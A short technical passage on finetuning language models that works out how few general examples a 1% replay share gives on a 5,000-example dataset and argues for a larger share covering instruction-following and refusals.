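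With a small dataset, a 1% replay share provides few general examples, roughly 50 in one epoch over 5,000 finetuning examples, or about one every six steps at batch size 16. Bethune and colleagues measured only loss on general text, so their 1% rule may not carry over to instruction-following or refusals. For an aligned model, a larger share that includes examples of both is a reasonable starting point.
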